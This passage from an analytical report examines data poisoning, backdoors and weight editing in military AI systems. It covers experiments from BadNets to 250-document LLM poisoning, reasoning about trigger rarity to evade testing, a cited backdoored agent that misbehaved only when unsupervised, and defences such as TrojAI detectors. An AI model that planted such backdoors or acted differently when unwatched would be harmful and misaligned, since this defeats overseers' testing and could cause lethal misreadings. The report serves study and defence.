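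Stuxnet also shows how much work precise access can take. Its builders, whom most experts believe were the United States and Israel, needed years of work and detailed knowledge of one plant's equipment. Changing one entry in a targeting database would take less engineering, perhaps only the account of a clerk with permission to edit records. The intruder would still have to get onto a classified network, learn which entry will matter and hope that no other copy of the record contradicts it. This preparation would have to happen in peacetime, but the final change could wait until the week of the strike, which is too late for any form of training-data poisoning.

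### Whether AI has made access cheaper

Hugging Face said an autonomous agent system carried out the July intrusion from beginning to end. In earlier attacks, hackers used AI for separate tasks such as writing code or fraudulent emails (Axios, *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*, 2026). METR counted about 700 agents in the attack. Few governments could assign 700 human hackers to attack one company for a weekend, although many of the agents may have been duplicating one another's work.

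The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, tests how well these models can hack without human help. Newer models have done much better than older ones. The tests are set exercises, so they measure hacking skill more than success against an alert defender.

Breaking in has therefore probably become easier, at least for attackers with access to a capable model and no safeguards in the way. The change is probably greatest at vendors, labelling firms and public libraries, whose networks can be reached from the internet. There is much less evidence about classified networks that no outside agent can contact. Neither the Hugging Face breach nor the institute's tests show that an agent can work out which dataset will train next year's air defence model and change it so that the model makes one chosen mistake. As Kunertova points out, a poisoner must still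 find the right data first, though searching through stolen files is the sort of work that agents do easily.

Defenders can use the same AI tools as intruders, but they can lose time to safety rules that an intruder avoids by running a model with its safeguards removed. Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and to reconstruct it afterwards. Axios reports that the company first tried leading commercial models for the analysis, but their safety rules blocked the work because it involved malware. The company then switched to GLM, a Chinese open model.

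## Can a small corruption produce a chosen misreading?

An intruder who can reach the data or the weights still has to make the model go wrong in the intended way. It is fairly easy to make a model worse in general, but making it wrong about one thing and right about everything else takes a different technique. A toy classifier, whose numbers are all invented, shows why.

### Shifting a threshold

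The classifier sorts radar tracks by speed alone. Its training data contain 100 civilian tracks, which average 240 metres per second, and 100 hostile ones, which average 400. It sets its threshold at the midpoint of the two averages, (240 + 400) / 2 = 320, and labels anything faster as hostile.

Suppose an intruder adds 20 false records of aircraft flying at 250 m/s, all labelled hostile. The hostile average falls to (100 × 400 + 20 × 250) / 120 = 375 m/s, and the threshold falls to (240 + 375) / 2 = 307.5 m/s. The classifier now labels a civilian aircraft flying at 310 m/s as hostile, though it previously classified that aircraft correctly.

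This attack is crude. The false records make up 9% of the data (20 of 220), and they change how the classifier reads every aircraft between 307.5 and 320 m/s, including slow hostile ones it used to miss. It still reads an airliner at 280 m/s as civilian. To make it read that airliner as hostile, the intruder would have to drag the hostile average below 320 m/s, which takes 115 false records, more than the number of genuine hostile records. By then, any test with civilian tracks between 280 and 320 m/s would show that something had gone wrong.

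### Teaching a marker

Now give the classifier a second input, a marker. It is 1 if the radar return contains some odd feature and 0 if it doesn't, and no clean track has the feature. The classifier computes

score = speed − 320 + w × marker

and labels the track hostile if the score is above zero. Training has to find the weight w. A common training method corrects each weight in proportion to the model's error and to the input that the weight multiplies:

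change in w = step size × (correct answer − prediction) × marker

For a clean track the marker is 0, so the change to w is 0 however large the error is. If w starts at 0, it will still be 0 after a million clean tracks.

The intruder adds 20 records of marked aircraft flying at 240 m/s and labels them hostile. At first each one scores −80, which the model classifies as civilian, so the program raises w. The clean tracks never lower it. The false records also shift the threshold, but the 200 clean tracks counteract this, and the effect weakens as w grows large enough to account for the false labels by itself. If w ends up at 100, a marked airliner at 240 m/s scores +20 and is classified as hostile, while an unmarked one still scores −80. Accuracy on clean tests stays the same because the marker is 0 in all of them, so w adds nothing to the score.

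The intruder still has to guess how far w will rise. If w is 100, a marked airliner at 210 m/s scores −10 and is classified as civilian.

Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, tried both techniques on small pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. They trained two linear models and a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) on 8,000 pictures from each set. Putting random false labels on 20% of the training digits lowered the accuracy of logistic regression, one of the linear models, by 7 percentage points, which anyone testing it would notice. For the backdoor, they added a white square to the corner of some training pictures and changed those pictures' labels to a single chosen class. With 5% of the training digits marked this way, logistic regression gave the chosen answer for 98.6% of marked test digits, while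 its accuracy on unmarked digits stayed within a tenth of a point of what it was without the backdoor. The backdoor's success rate was at least 96.7% in every run.

### From road signs to tanks

This line of research began with the experiment in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). In its scenario, a customer pays an outside firm to train a model, tests the model on pictures the firm has never seen, and accepts it if it is accurate enough. The firm is the attacker, so it controls all of the training.

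The first experiment used images of digits, with a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. It covered all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. In the worst case, the system failed to produce the chosen misreading for 0.09% of digits with the trigger, and its error rate on digits without it rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

Next they trained a detector on American road signs to read stop signs as speed-limit signs when a trigger about the size of a Post-it note appeared at the bottom. The detector misread marked stop signs this way 90.3% of the time with a yellow square, 93.7% with a picture of a flower and 94.2% with a picture of a bomb. Gu and colleagues describe accuracy on unmarked signs as comparable to that of an uncorrupted model, and the average was close. But the version with the bomb trigger recognised only 76.3% of unmarked speed-limit signs, against 88.3%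 for the uncorrupted model, so a customer who tested it carefully might have rejected it. They also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, and in a single photograph the model read the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

Military vehicles have proved harder. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, collected 1,456 public pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks, and used them to retrain two widely used object detectors. In part of the training set, they blended a small patterned patch into the corner of each picture and relabelled the vehicles as military trucks. They wanted the detectors to identify anything in a patched picture as a military truck. The ranges below cover nine patch sizes. The F1 score, out of 100, combines the share of vehicles a detector finds with the share of its detections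 that are right.

| Detector | Share of pictures poisoned | Attack success rate | F1 score on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | None | – | 94.2 |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17–29% | 77–86 |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35–52% | 62–75 |
| YOLOv10 | None | – | 94.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5–10% | 88–92 |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17–39% | 80–86 |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37–50% | 65–77 |

The attacker had to corrupt two in five pictures to succeed even half the time, and by then the detector was performing visibly badly. Liezenga and colleagues also noticed that, in many cases, the poisoned detectors misread clean pictures as trucks about as often as patched ones, or more often. They suspect that the false labels caused most of the misreadings and the patch caused few, which in the toy example would mean that the attack moved the threshold but hardly taught the detector to respond to the marker.

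Two differences may explain why this attack did so much worse than the yellow note. Gu and colleagues put the trigger on the object itself and controlled the training, whereas in the TNO experiment the patch sat in the corner of the picture, away from the vehicles, and the imagined attacker could change only the data. The same attack had done better on everyday photographs, with success rates of 48.5% and 75.7% on two standard collections when its inventors poisoned 30% of the pictures. The TNO result is therefore fair evidence that one published method works badly on military vehicles, but it doesn't rule out a better method. The collection was also small and taken mostly from the ground, so it represents drone footage poorly. Liezenga and colleagues point out that subtler attacks on simple image classifiers already need much less poisoned data, and warn that the risk would grow if somebody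 adapted them to object detectors.

### Gibberish on cue

Language models train on so much text that for years an attacker seemed to need an enormous amount of poisoned text to corrupt one. Earlier experiments had set that amount as a share of the training text, for example 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents.

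The experiment with 250 planted documents, which those who fear corruption often cite, undermined that assumption. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, described it in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish.

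With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size tested learned to write gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. With 100 documents, the attack failed. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 already means noticeably garbled writing, and the trigger caused rises of more than 200.

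Other behaviours followed the same pattern. An existing model with 6.9 billion weights learned to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. In fine-tuning, a model with 8 billion weights learned to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely protected it. Owners therefore can't rely on a large volume of clean data to counteract poisoned examples.

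But none of these behaviours is a false statement about the world. An officer whose software starts printing gibberish knows at once that it has broken, so the effect is closer to switching the system off than to making it misread something. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents.

The 250 documents also have to end up in the training set, and developers filter what they collect. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that attackers could plant material through public discussion pages, and they developed a way to estimate how much of it survives collection and filtering. If, hypothetically, one planted comment in 20 survived, an attacker would have to post 5,000 to deliver 250.

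After that comes post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive a realistic version of it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned to make the models issue a command of the attacker's choosing whenever a trigger appeared. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks on a computer.

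The backdoor survived, and in the most successful version the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the test requests. The smallest agent, with 0.6 billion weights, did so for 13.1%. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command. After the poisoned stage of training, the largest models scored 58.5% on general ability tests, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose worked better than sample conversations that demonstrated it.

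The headline figure measures the chance of at least one success in 32 tries, so it is compatible with a success rate as low as 8% on a single try (1 − 0.92³² is about 0.93). One success in 32 is enough for an attacker with thousands of victims, but not for one who needs a particular answer on a particular night. Reaching the headline figure also took 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times as many as the 250 documents contained, though the attack still worked occasionally with about 500,000.

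### Planting a false belief

A misreading that is useful to an attacker usually requires the model to treat something false as true, such as that a village is empty or that a certain convoy carries rockets. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes a 2025 experiment by Alber and colleagues that came closer to this with medical language models. They made medical misinformation 0.001% of a model's training data. Harmful answers to prompts written to provoke them rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same. This small amount of misinformation therefore increased bad medical advice overall, but it did not produce a chosen wrong answer about a particular patient.

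To plant a specific falsehood, researchers usually have a language model write thousands of articles, textbook passages and commentaries that take the falsehood for granted, and then retrain the target model on them. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes typically using 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each for every falsehood, such as the claim that Kansas voters accepted an abortion ban they in fact rejected. That is about 20 million tokens per falsehood, nearly 50 times as many as in the gibberish experiment, although the researchers planting falsehoods were not looking for the smallest amount that would work.

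The documents don't need to be convincing. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports an experiment that started with poor documents, some with unfilled placeholders for names, and had the model Claude revise different features of them. It mattered that the documents agreed with one another and stated the falsehood directly, but how credible they looked made little difference.

All this applies to an intruder who can retrain a model at will. A propagandist who publishes on the public web also has to compete with every accurate page on the subject.

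Getting a model to repeat a falsehood may not be enough to mislead a targeting staff, which seldom asks its software general-knowledge questions. The staff asks for a list or a recommendation, and the falsehood has to influence that. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested how much planted falsehoods affect a model's decisions. They trained eight models, with between 0.5 and 48 billion weights, on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 statements for each false fact. For comparison, they trained matching models the same way on true statements.

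When asked directly, the poisoned models preferred the false capital 95.8–100% of the time. They were then used in a game where a fixed program had to pick a country's capital from eight cities, using only the model's answers to seven questions. Each question asked whether the capital was one of four named cities, and the program could correct for one wrong answer. Poisoning increased how often the program picked the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

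Error correction gave the program a little protection, but the corruption had only a weak effect even before that stage. On single questions that separated the true capital from the planted one, the smallest model gave the answer that fit the planted one 42.4% of the time. Models trained on honest data did so about 27–29% of the time.

Poisoning also caused errors that the attacker had not chosen. Gemma-2-9B picked the right city in 88.1% of games after honest training and 61.7% after poisoning, a drop of 26.4 points. Its picks of the planted capital rose by only 10.3 points, so most of the extra errors were picks of a third city. The effect could also be present when a direct question did not reveal the poisoning. In a version with half the dose, the smallest model switched from the right capital to the planted one in 63 games, and 26 of these involved false facts on which it still favored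 the true answer when asked directly.

This result is discouraging for an attacker who wants to cause one particular mistake, but encouraging for one who only wants the enemy's staff to make worse decisions. The models were small by current standards. A falsehood about an obscure militia might also work better than one about a widely known fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, because fewer texts would contradict it.

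Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people over fires of all kinds, but had charged only 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The researchers mixed 100 passages based on the posts into a model's training text, where they made up 1.76% of the total. They then asked the trained models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, mostly using prompts that didn't mention arson. Claims of arson arrests appeared in 15 of the 36 answers, including seven of the nine public briefings, compared with one in 36 after neutral training.

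The result varied between training runs, from two of 12 answers to eight of 12. Many models that repeated the story did not reproduce the number. If that holds more widely, poisoning is better suited to slanting a commander's briefing than to planting an exact figure such as a set of coordinates.

### Four ways to corrupt a system

*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, treats poisoned data, poisoned models and hostile fine-tuning as separate attacks. Altering the data a system consults is a fourth method. The ratings used to compare the four are judgements based on the experiments in this section and the cases of access described earlier.

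| Method | Access needed | Precision | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning the training data | A way to get material into the dataset, with no contact with the model | Low for facts, higher for a simple response to a trigger. The attacker can't test the result | Until the owner trains a new model on clean data. It returns if the owner uses the poisoned data again |
| Changing weights directly | A copy of the model file and permission to replace it | High for one fact or cue, though larger changes do more collateral damage | Until the next version. Retraining weakens it |
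| Retraining after an intrusion | The same, plus computing power and prepared examples | Fairly high, because the intruder can test and adjust | Until the next version. Retraining may weaken it |
| Altering consulted data | Permission to edit a record, or control of a source the system reads | Very high where the output depends on one record | Until somebody corrects or replaces the record |

The poisoner's main handicap is that he can't test his attack. In the TNO experiment, the best patch size varied with the detector and the dose in no clear pattern, and Liezenga and colleagues remark that a real attacker would presumably be unable to find it by trial and error. An intruder who has stolen the model, however, can test many versions on his own computers and put back the one that works.

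Direct changes to the weights can be very narrow. Mithril Security's altered model with the false moon-landing answer, known as PoisonGPT, is an example. According to *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, it relied on a technique called Rank-One Model Editing. A layer of a language model multiplies its input, a list of numbers x, by a grid of weights W. The edit adds a small correction built from two lists, u and v, so that the layer's output changes from Wx to

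Wx + u × (v · x)

The editor chooses v so that v · x is large when the text concerns the chosen subject and close to zero otherwise. The list u pushes the answer towards the falsehood. This works like the toy marker, with v · x as the marker and u as the weight w, except that the cue is now a topic. The editor doesn't have to write 40,000 documents. But the edit changes only one of the associations the model has learned about the subject, so a differently worded question may still get the true answer.

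Gu and colleagues also changed weights by hand, to strengthen a backdoor that retraining had weakened. They had retrained their American road-sign model on Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting customer might, after which the trigger cut its accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%. In the American model, they had found groups of neurons that responded only to the trigger. When they multiplied the weights feeding those neurons by 20 and repeated the Swedish retraining, accuracy fell to 45.1% on signs with the trigger and 68.3% on clean signs. Multiplying by 100 lowered these figures to 30.8% and 59.4%. The larger multiplier would have made the tampering easier to notice because it reduced accuracy on clean signs more.

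A model seems to hold a falsehood less firmly when it only looks it up than when it has been trained on it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compared models retrained on 10,000 documents per false fact with models that were given the falsehood only in their instructions. The second group abandoned the falsehood more easily when a user argued with them, even after special training to accept whatever the instructions stated. A database record isn't quite the same as an instruction, but a model may well treat it similarly. This weakness matters little to an attacker, because an officer will argue with an answer only if he already doubts it.

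An attacker can cause a misreading by falsifying a record, without changing the model that reads it. In the toy example, changing one recorded speed from 240 to 330 m/s makes an untouched classifier label that aircraft, and no other, as hostile. This is the only method that can easily produce a single chosen error, provided that no second source contradicts the record. Kiribuchi and colleagues assume that the owner of a typical system regularly retrains its model on data from daily operations, so a false record that nobody corrects could later become training data and have a longer effect.

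### What remains hard

An attacker who can't edit the relevant record still finds it difficult to cause only the intended error. Side effects occurred in most of these experiments, from the unrecognised speed-limit signs to the games that ended on a third city. In peacetime, a side effect can ruin the whole operation. If a model starts to flag a few extra airliners in June, engineers will probably investigate and retrain it, which may also remove the backdoor meant for October.

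Retraining sometimes removes a backdoor and sometimes doesn't, so neither attackers nor defenders can count on the result. In the Swedish test, the trigger still did harm after retraining, but Gu and colleagues measured only a general loss of accuracy, so it isn't clear whether any chosen misreading survived. The customer in that test also retrained only the last layers of the model, which helped the attacker. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened the switch to German, at speeds that depended on how they had mixed in the poison and that they couldn't fully explain. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted was almost as strong after post-training as before. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme, call complete removal an unsolved problem. Even replacing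 the model may not help against poisoned data, if the new supplier trains on the same text.

The trigger also has to appear at the right moment. If it is a naturally occurring feature, the attacker can't choose which aircraft carries it, and a rarer feature is less likely to turn up in testing but takes longer to appear in the war. Suppose the feature occurs in one radar track in 10,000, the army tests its classifier on 5,000 tracks, and 200 aircraft a night pass near the front. The chance that the feature turns up during testing is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%, and in the war it appears once every 50 nights on average. If the feature is ten times rarer, the chance falls to about 5%, but it appears only once every 500 nights on average.

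Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of trigger. One was a string of odd characters that never occurs in normal text, so the attacker would have to place it where the agent would read it. The other was a company's name in a file path, which appears on that company's computers without the attacker's help. The attack succeeded 92.7% of the time with the company name and 10.5% of the time with the odd characters.

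Timing is easiest for an attacker who wants to hide his own equipment. He can keep the mark secret until the night before his trucks move, then paint it on them. If he wants the enemy to shoot down someone else's airliner, he can't paint it, so he has to build the backdoor months ahead around a feature the airliner already has. He then has to hope that the aircraft flies past a battery that uses the corrupted system when the crew is ready to fire.

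## Would testing and monitoring find the corruption?

Before installing a model, an army usually tests it on cases whose answers the testers already know. That test would have caught the poisoned vehicle detectors in the TNO experiment, because they did visibly worse on clean pictures. It would miss a well-made backdoor, because the test cases don't contain the trigger.

An experiment from Norway's defence research establishment shows how much such a test can miss. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026), Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues trained a small model to sort records of network traffic into harmless and malicious. They planted a trigger in 1% of the data by setting one field to 66, just outside its normal range of 62 to 64, and labelled malicious records with that value as harmless. The model classified 99.29% of clean records correctly.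 When the researchers added the trigger, the share of malicious records it recognised fell from 91.34% to 5.19%.

Even with the trigger in every test record, overall accuracy was 97.79%, because only two or three records in a hundred were malicious and the model got nearly all the harmless ones right. Testers should check accuracy separately for each category, particularly rare and important ones such as airliners near a front.

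Testers would still need to find the trigger, and guessing it is impractical. If the trigger is three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities (50,000³). Trying them all at a million per second would take about four years.

### Screening the training data

One alternative is to catch poisoned pictures before training. Liezenga and colleagues, who ran the TNO experiment, also built a filter called AutoDetect that searches pictures for planted patches. It uses an autoencoder, a model that compresses a picture and rebuilds it. They trained it on everyday photographs, so it rebuilds familiar scenes well and strange patterns badly. AutoDetect measures the rebuilding error in small windows across the picture. It flags the picture if the worst window has a larger error than nearly all the windows in a clean sample.

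The researchers scored AutoDetect by its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen poisoned picture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. AutoDetect scored 0.941 on the military vehicles, and 0.965 and 0.970 on two collections of everyday photographs. Several methods borrowed from factory inspection, where cameras search for faulty products, did little better than random guessing.

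AutoDetect is weak on small patches. On everyday photographs, a patch 15 pixels wide brought its score down to 0.527, and one 10 pixels wide to 0.503. The 10-pixel patch had the highest success rate, 39.4%, of the nine sizes Liezenga and colleagues tried against the newer of their two vehicle detectors with 30% of the pictures poisoned. They nevertheless doubt that such small patches can poison a model well enough to matter. If the false labels caused most of the damage, as they suspect, a filter that searches for patches does not target the main cause.

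The filter also needs some pictures that the defender knows are clean. For the military collection, 99 were enough, and a person could check that many by hand in an afternoon. The researchers tested the filter only on patches added digitally, so nobody knows how well it would find a painted panel in a real photograph. It would also let through a picture of a rocket launcher under a grain lorry's canvas, because the picture is genuine and only the analyst's label is wrong.

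### Examining the finished model

Buyers often get a model without its training data. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, designed its TrojAI programme for this situation. The programme began in 2020, and Reese and colleagues completed its final report in January 2026. Most of the programme's work was on how to decide whether a finished model contains a backdoor, given only the model and perhaps a few clean inputs.

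The most successful approach was to reconstruct the trigger. The defender chooses a possible target answer, such as "hostile", and a program searches for one small change that makes the model give that answer for every input in a set of ordinary ones. This is far faster than guessing, because the program can calculate which way to adjust each part of the input to raise the score for "hostile". The defender repeats the search for every possible answer. If one answer needs a much smaller change than the others, the model is suspect.

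In the toy classifier with the marker, the search would soon find that setting the marker to 1 makes the classifier label an ordinary airliner hostile. In a clean copy, where the marker's weight is 0, changing the marker would do nothing. Real searches take a lot of computing power, and they rely on the trigger being small and always looking much the same. They work less well when several triggers lead to the same answer, or when the trigger resembles normal data.

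Weight analysis examines a model's weights for signs of a backdoor without running the model. A backdoored classifier has to label almost any input "hostile" when the trigger is present, which can leave unusually large positive weights leading to that answer. One team looked for these outliers. Others collected hundreds of clean and backdoored models and trained a second model to tell them apart by their weights. Once trained, the second model works quickly, but it gives only a probability that a model is backdoored, without a trigger that an engineer could check.

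Høyheim and colleagues examined the model's activity instead. For each record that the model classified as harmless, they calculated how much each input field had contributed to that classification, and then grouped records with similar patterns. One group contained 3,233 records, all with the value 66 in the doctored field. They cut the connections from that field that these records used. The model then detected 90.91% of malicious records even with the trigger present, and its accuracy on clean data didn't fall.

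The repair is impressive and needed no retraining, but the model had only about 10,500 weights, and the researchers had planted the backdoor themselves in a single synthetic dataset. The method also works only on data that include the trigger, so an owner who never received the poisoned records could not use it. Even with the right data, a specialist has to judge whether the odd field ought to matter, because the method can't distinguish sabotage from an accidental quirk of training.

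### How the detectors did in TrojAI

TrojAI's testers, led by NIST, built 19,264 models and put backdoors in about half of them. The models ranged from tiny networks to language models with 9 billion weights. Research teams submitted detectors as packaged software, and NIST ran them offline on models the teams had never seen. Each AUC score in the table is the chance that a detector rates a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one. The reconstruction column shows the best team's result, and the weights column shows the result for the basic version of one method. A dash marks a comparison with no figure.

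| Kind of model | Trigger reconstruction | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, 2020–21 | 0.91–0.93 | – |
| Image classifiers, 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detectors, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors, 2023 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Classifiers of the mood of a text, 2021 | 0.94–0.95 | – |
| Question-answering models, 2023 | – | 0.97 |
| Game-playing agents, 2023 | 1.00 | 0.89–1.00 |
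| Detectors of hackers' network traffic, 2024 | 0.71 | – |
| Large language models, 2024 | 1.00 | – |

These scores are high, but they aren't the share of backdoors caught. They also come from a test in which half the models had backdoors, and nobody expects that share among the models armies buy. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. Out of 1,000 models, it will probably flag the backdoored one and about 100 clean ones. Such a detector can help decide which models to examine more closely, but a flag alone would be a poor reason to reject a model.

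Some of the false alarms in TrojAI came from what the programme called natural trojans. A clean model may learn a bad shortcut, such as that grass in a picture means a cow, and then react to grass much as a backdoored model reacts to its trigger. An enemy who discovered the shortcut could exploit it without corrupting the model, so the owner may want to fix it even though nobody planted it.

Detectors often failed on models unlike those they were built on. Weight analysis scored 0.96 on one set of object detectors but 0.52 on the next, where none of the seven versions the team tried scored above 0.56. The testers also took detectors built for three rounds of image classifiers and ran them on models from the other rounds. Many did well in their own round and badly in the others, although one team's entries became more general over time. Changes in how a model was trained, such as the number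 of passes through the data, could make a detector less reliable, and less accurate models were harder to judge.

This is a problem for an air force with a one-of-a-kind radar model, because nobody has a collection of backdoored radar models to train a detector on. The air force could build its own collection. TrojAI's simpler image models took five to ten hours each to train on one high-end processor. At that rate, 200 practice models would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours of computing, which is cheap by military standards. A similar collection of large language models would cost far more, and in either case the practice backdoors might not resemble the enemy's.

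### Scanning language models

The perfect score for language models in the table comes from a test set of only 12 models. One of the winning tools, BAIT, searches for the text the attacker wants the model to write rather than for the trigger. A language model produces text one token (roughly a word) at a time, based on the tokens before it. If someone has trained it to write a fixed sentence when the trigger appears, it will tend to finish that sentence once it has the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore adds each word in the vocabulary after many ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues with unusually high probability. In its developers' trials on 125 models, BAIT averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods.

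The BAIT scanner is suited to finding a backdoor that makes a model print a piece of propaganda or a harmful command. It seems much less suited to finding one that makes a model leave the word "school" out of a target summary, because that backdoor doesn't produce a fixed sentence for the scanner to find.

Weaker backdoors can also be harder to detect. The official language-model test included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. Four detectors had scored perfectly on that test, but when the testers tried them on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, results varied widely and the worst did no better than guessing. Scores fell much less for detectors used on smaller question-answering models, typically by less than 0.05. An attacker who needs only one error among hundreds of readings a day might well accept a less reliable backdoor that was harder to detect.

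Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem. The number of possible inputs is enormous, and a trigger can be a phrase, an idea or the course of a conversation. They also report that researchers who ran TrojAI's detectors on models from public libraries found no coordinated attack on widely used AI. This is mildly reassuring, but the detectors transfer so poorly to unfamiliar models that they could have missed one.

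### Watching the model in use

A defender can also watch for the trigger while the system is running. One method, called STRIP, lays other pictures over the incoming one and runs the model on each combination. If the incoming picture is clean, the model's output changes as the overlays hide parts of the scene, but if it contains a trigger, the output may stay the same. The system can then hold that reading back for a person to check.

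TrojAI's testers tried to detect backdoors in language models with linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. When the backdoor made the model produce its planted text immediately after the trigger, the best probes averaged an AUC of 0.998. When the planted text could appear anywhere later, the average fell to 0.865. The testers trained the probes on examples of the backdoor at work, which a defender rarely has.

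It is easier to keep statistics on a model's outputs, so that an army could notice if its classifier reported twice as many hostile aircraft as the month before. This would help against poisoning that makes a model worse in general. It would help much less against a backdoor meant to be used on a single night, because nothing unusual would appear in the statistics until somebody had already fired. The attacker may also plan for monitoring. Reese and colleagues cite an experiment in which a backdoored AI agent first looked for signs that a person was supervising it, and misbehaved only when it found none.

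### A proof that some backdoors can't be found

In 2022 the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir published *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, which concerns a customer who hires an untrustworthy firm to train a model. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the firm can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. An efficient test is one whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows, which rules out trying every possible input.

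The paper's main construction uses a digital signature, a string of digits that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The firm trains an honest classifier and adds a component that treats some fine details of each input as a message and others as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component changes the answer. Otherwise, the model gives the same answer as the honest classifier. A customer who can only submit inputs and read the answers would have to forge a signature to see any difference, and cryptographers believe that no efficient method can do that.

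A customer who can read the weights might notice the extra component. For one simple family of models, Goldwasser and colleagues showed how a firm could hide the corruption even from that customer. These models begin with a large set of random numbers, and training adjusts only the final layer. The firm draws the numbers from a doctored source that hides a secret pattern. Even with all the weights and training data, the customer would have to solve a hard mathematical problem, related to those that protect some modern encryption, to tell these numbers from ordinary random ones.

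Høyheim and colleagues cite the paper when they write that nobody can guarantee that a model is free of backdoors. The warning is fair for anyone buying a model from a supplier who may be hostile. But the proof assumes that the attacker controls all of the training, so it doesn't apply to someone who slips 250 documents into a public archive. The stronger result, that a backdoor can stay hidden even from a customer who can read the weights, is for models far simpler than those that read satellite images or write briefings. The trigger also has to reach the model with almost every digit intact. An enemy could probably manage that with a doctored file, but a signature painted on a truck would be unlikely to survive being filmed by a drone from a distance in bad light.

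The proof also doesn't rule out removing a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan have since shown, with other colleagues, that this is possible for some simple mathematical functions. TrojAI tested the same idea on street-sign classifiers. One team's correction method reduced the triggers' success rate to 7% and kept accuracy on clean pictures at 96% or more. Simply deleting suspicious weights left the triggers working 24% of the time. It also cut the accuracy of models that had never had a backdoor to 51%, so a poor removal method can cause more misreadings than the backdoor would have.

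### Protection without detection

Several safeguards reduce the danger even if no one finds the corruption, but each leaves gaps. The safeguards for data that AI systems consult differ from those for models.

| Safeguard | What it protects against | Gap for models | Gap for consulted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed provenance | Changes to a file after its maker signed it | Poison that was there before the signature | A false entry by someone with permission to edit |
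| Trusted copies and rollback | Recent tampering, once somebody suspects it | Poison older than the oldest copy | Restoring an old database also restores outdated facts |
| Independent sensors | A corrupted reading from one sensor | A fault in the software that combines the sensors | Facts that no sensor can detect, such as who lives in a house |
| Separately built models that must agree | A backdoor in one of them | Shared training data | All the models read the same false record |

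Signed provenance relies on a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a buyer can check that the model on the air force's computer is the one the supplier signed. This would stop an intruder who swaps the file afterwards, but not the invented intruder who altered the training recordings in March, because the company would unknowingly sign the poisoned model in April. Signatures can also fail if somebody steals the key. Parts of Stuxnet carried valid signatures made with certificates stolen from two Taiwanese companies.

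Restoring an earlier version works well when the owner knows roughly when the corruption began. But a poisoned model may have been in service for years, and the last clean version may not recognise the enemy's newer aircraft. For a database, a log of every change is usually the better remedy, because it lets staff undo one entry and keep the rest. If staff review the log, they can also investigate suspicious changes, such as the deletion of a clinic from the map two days before a strike.

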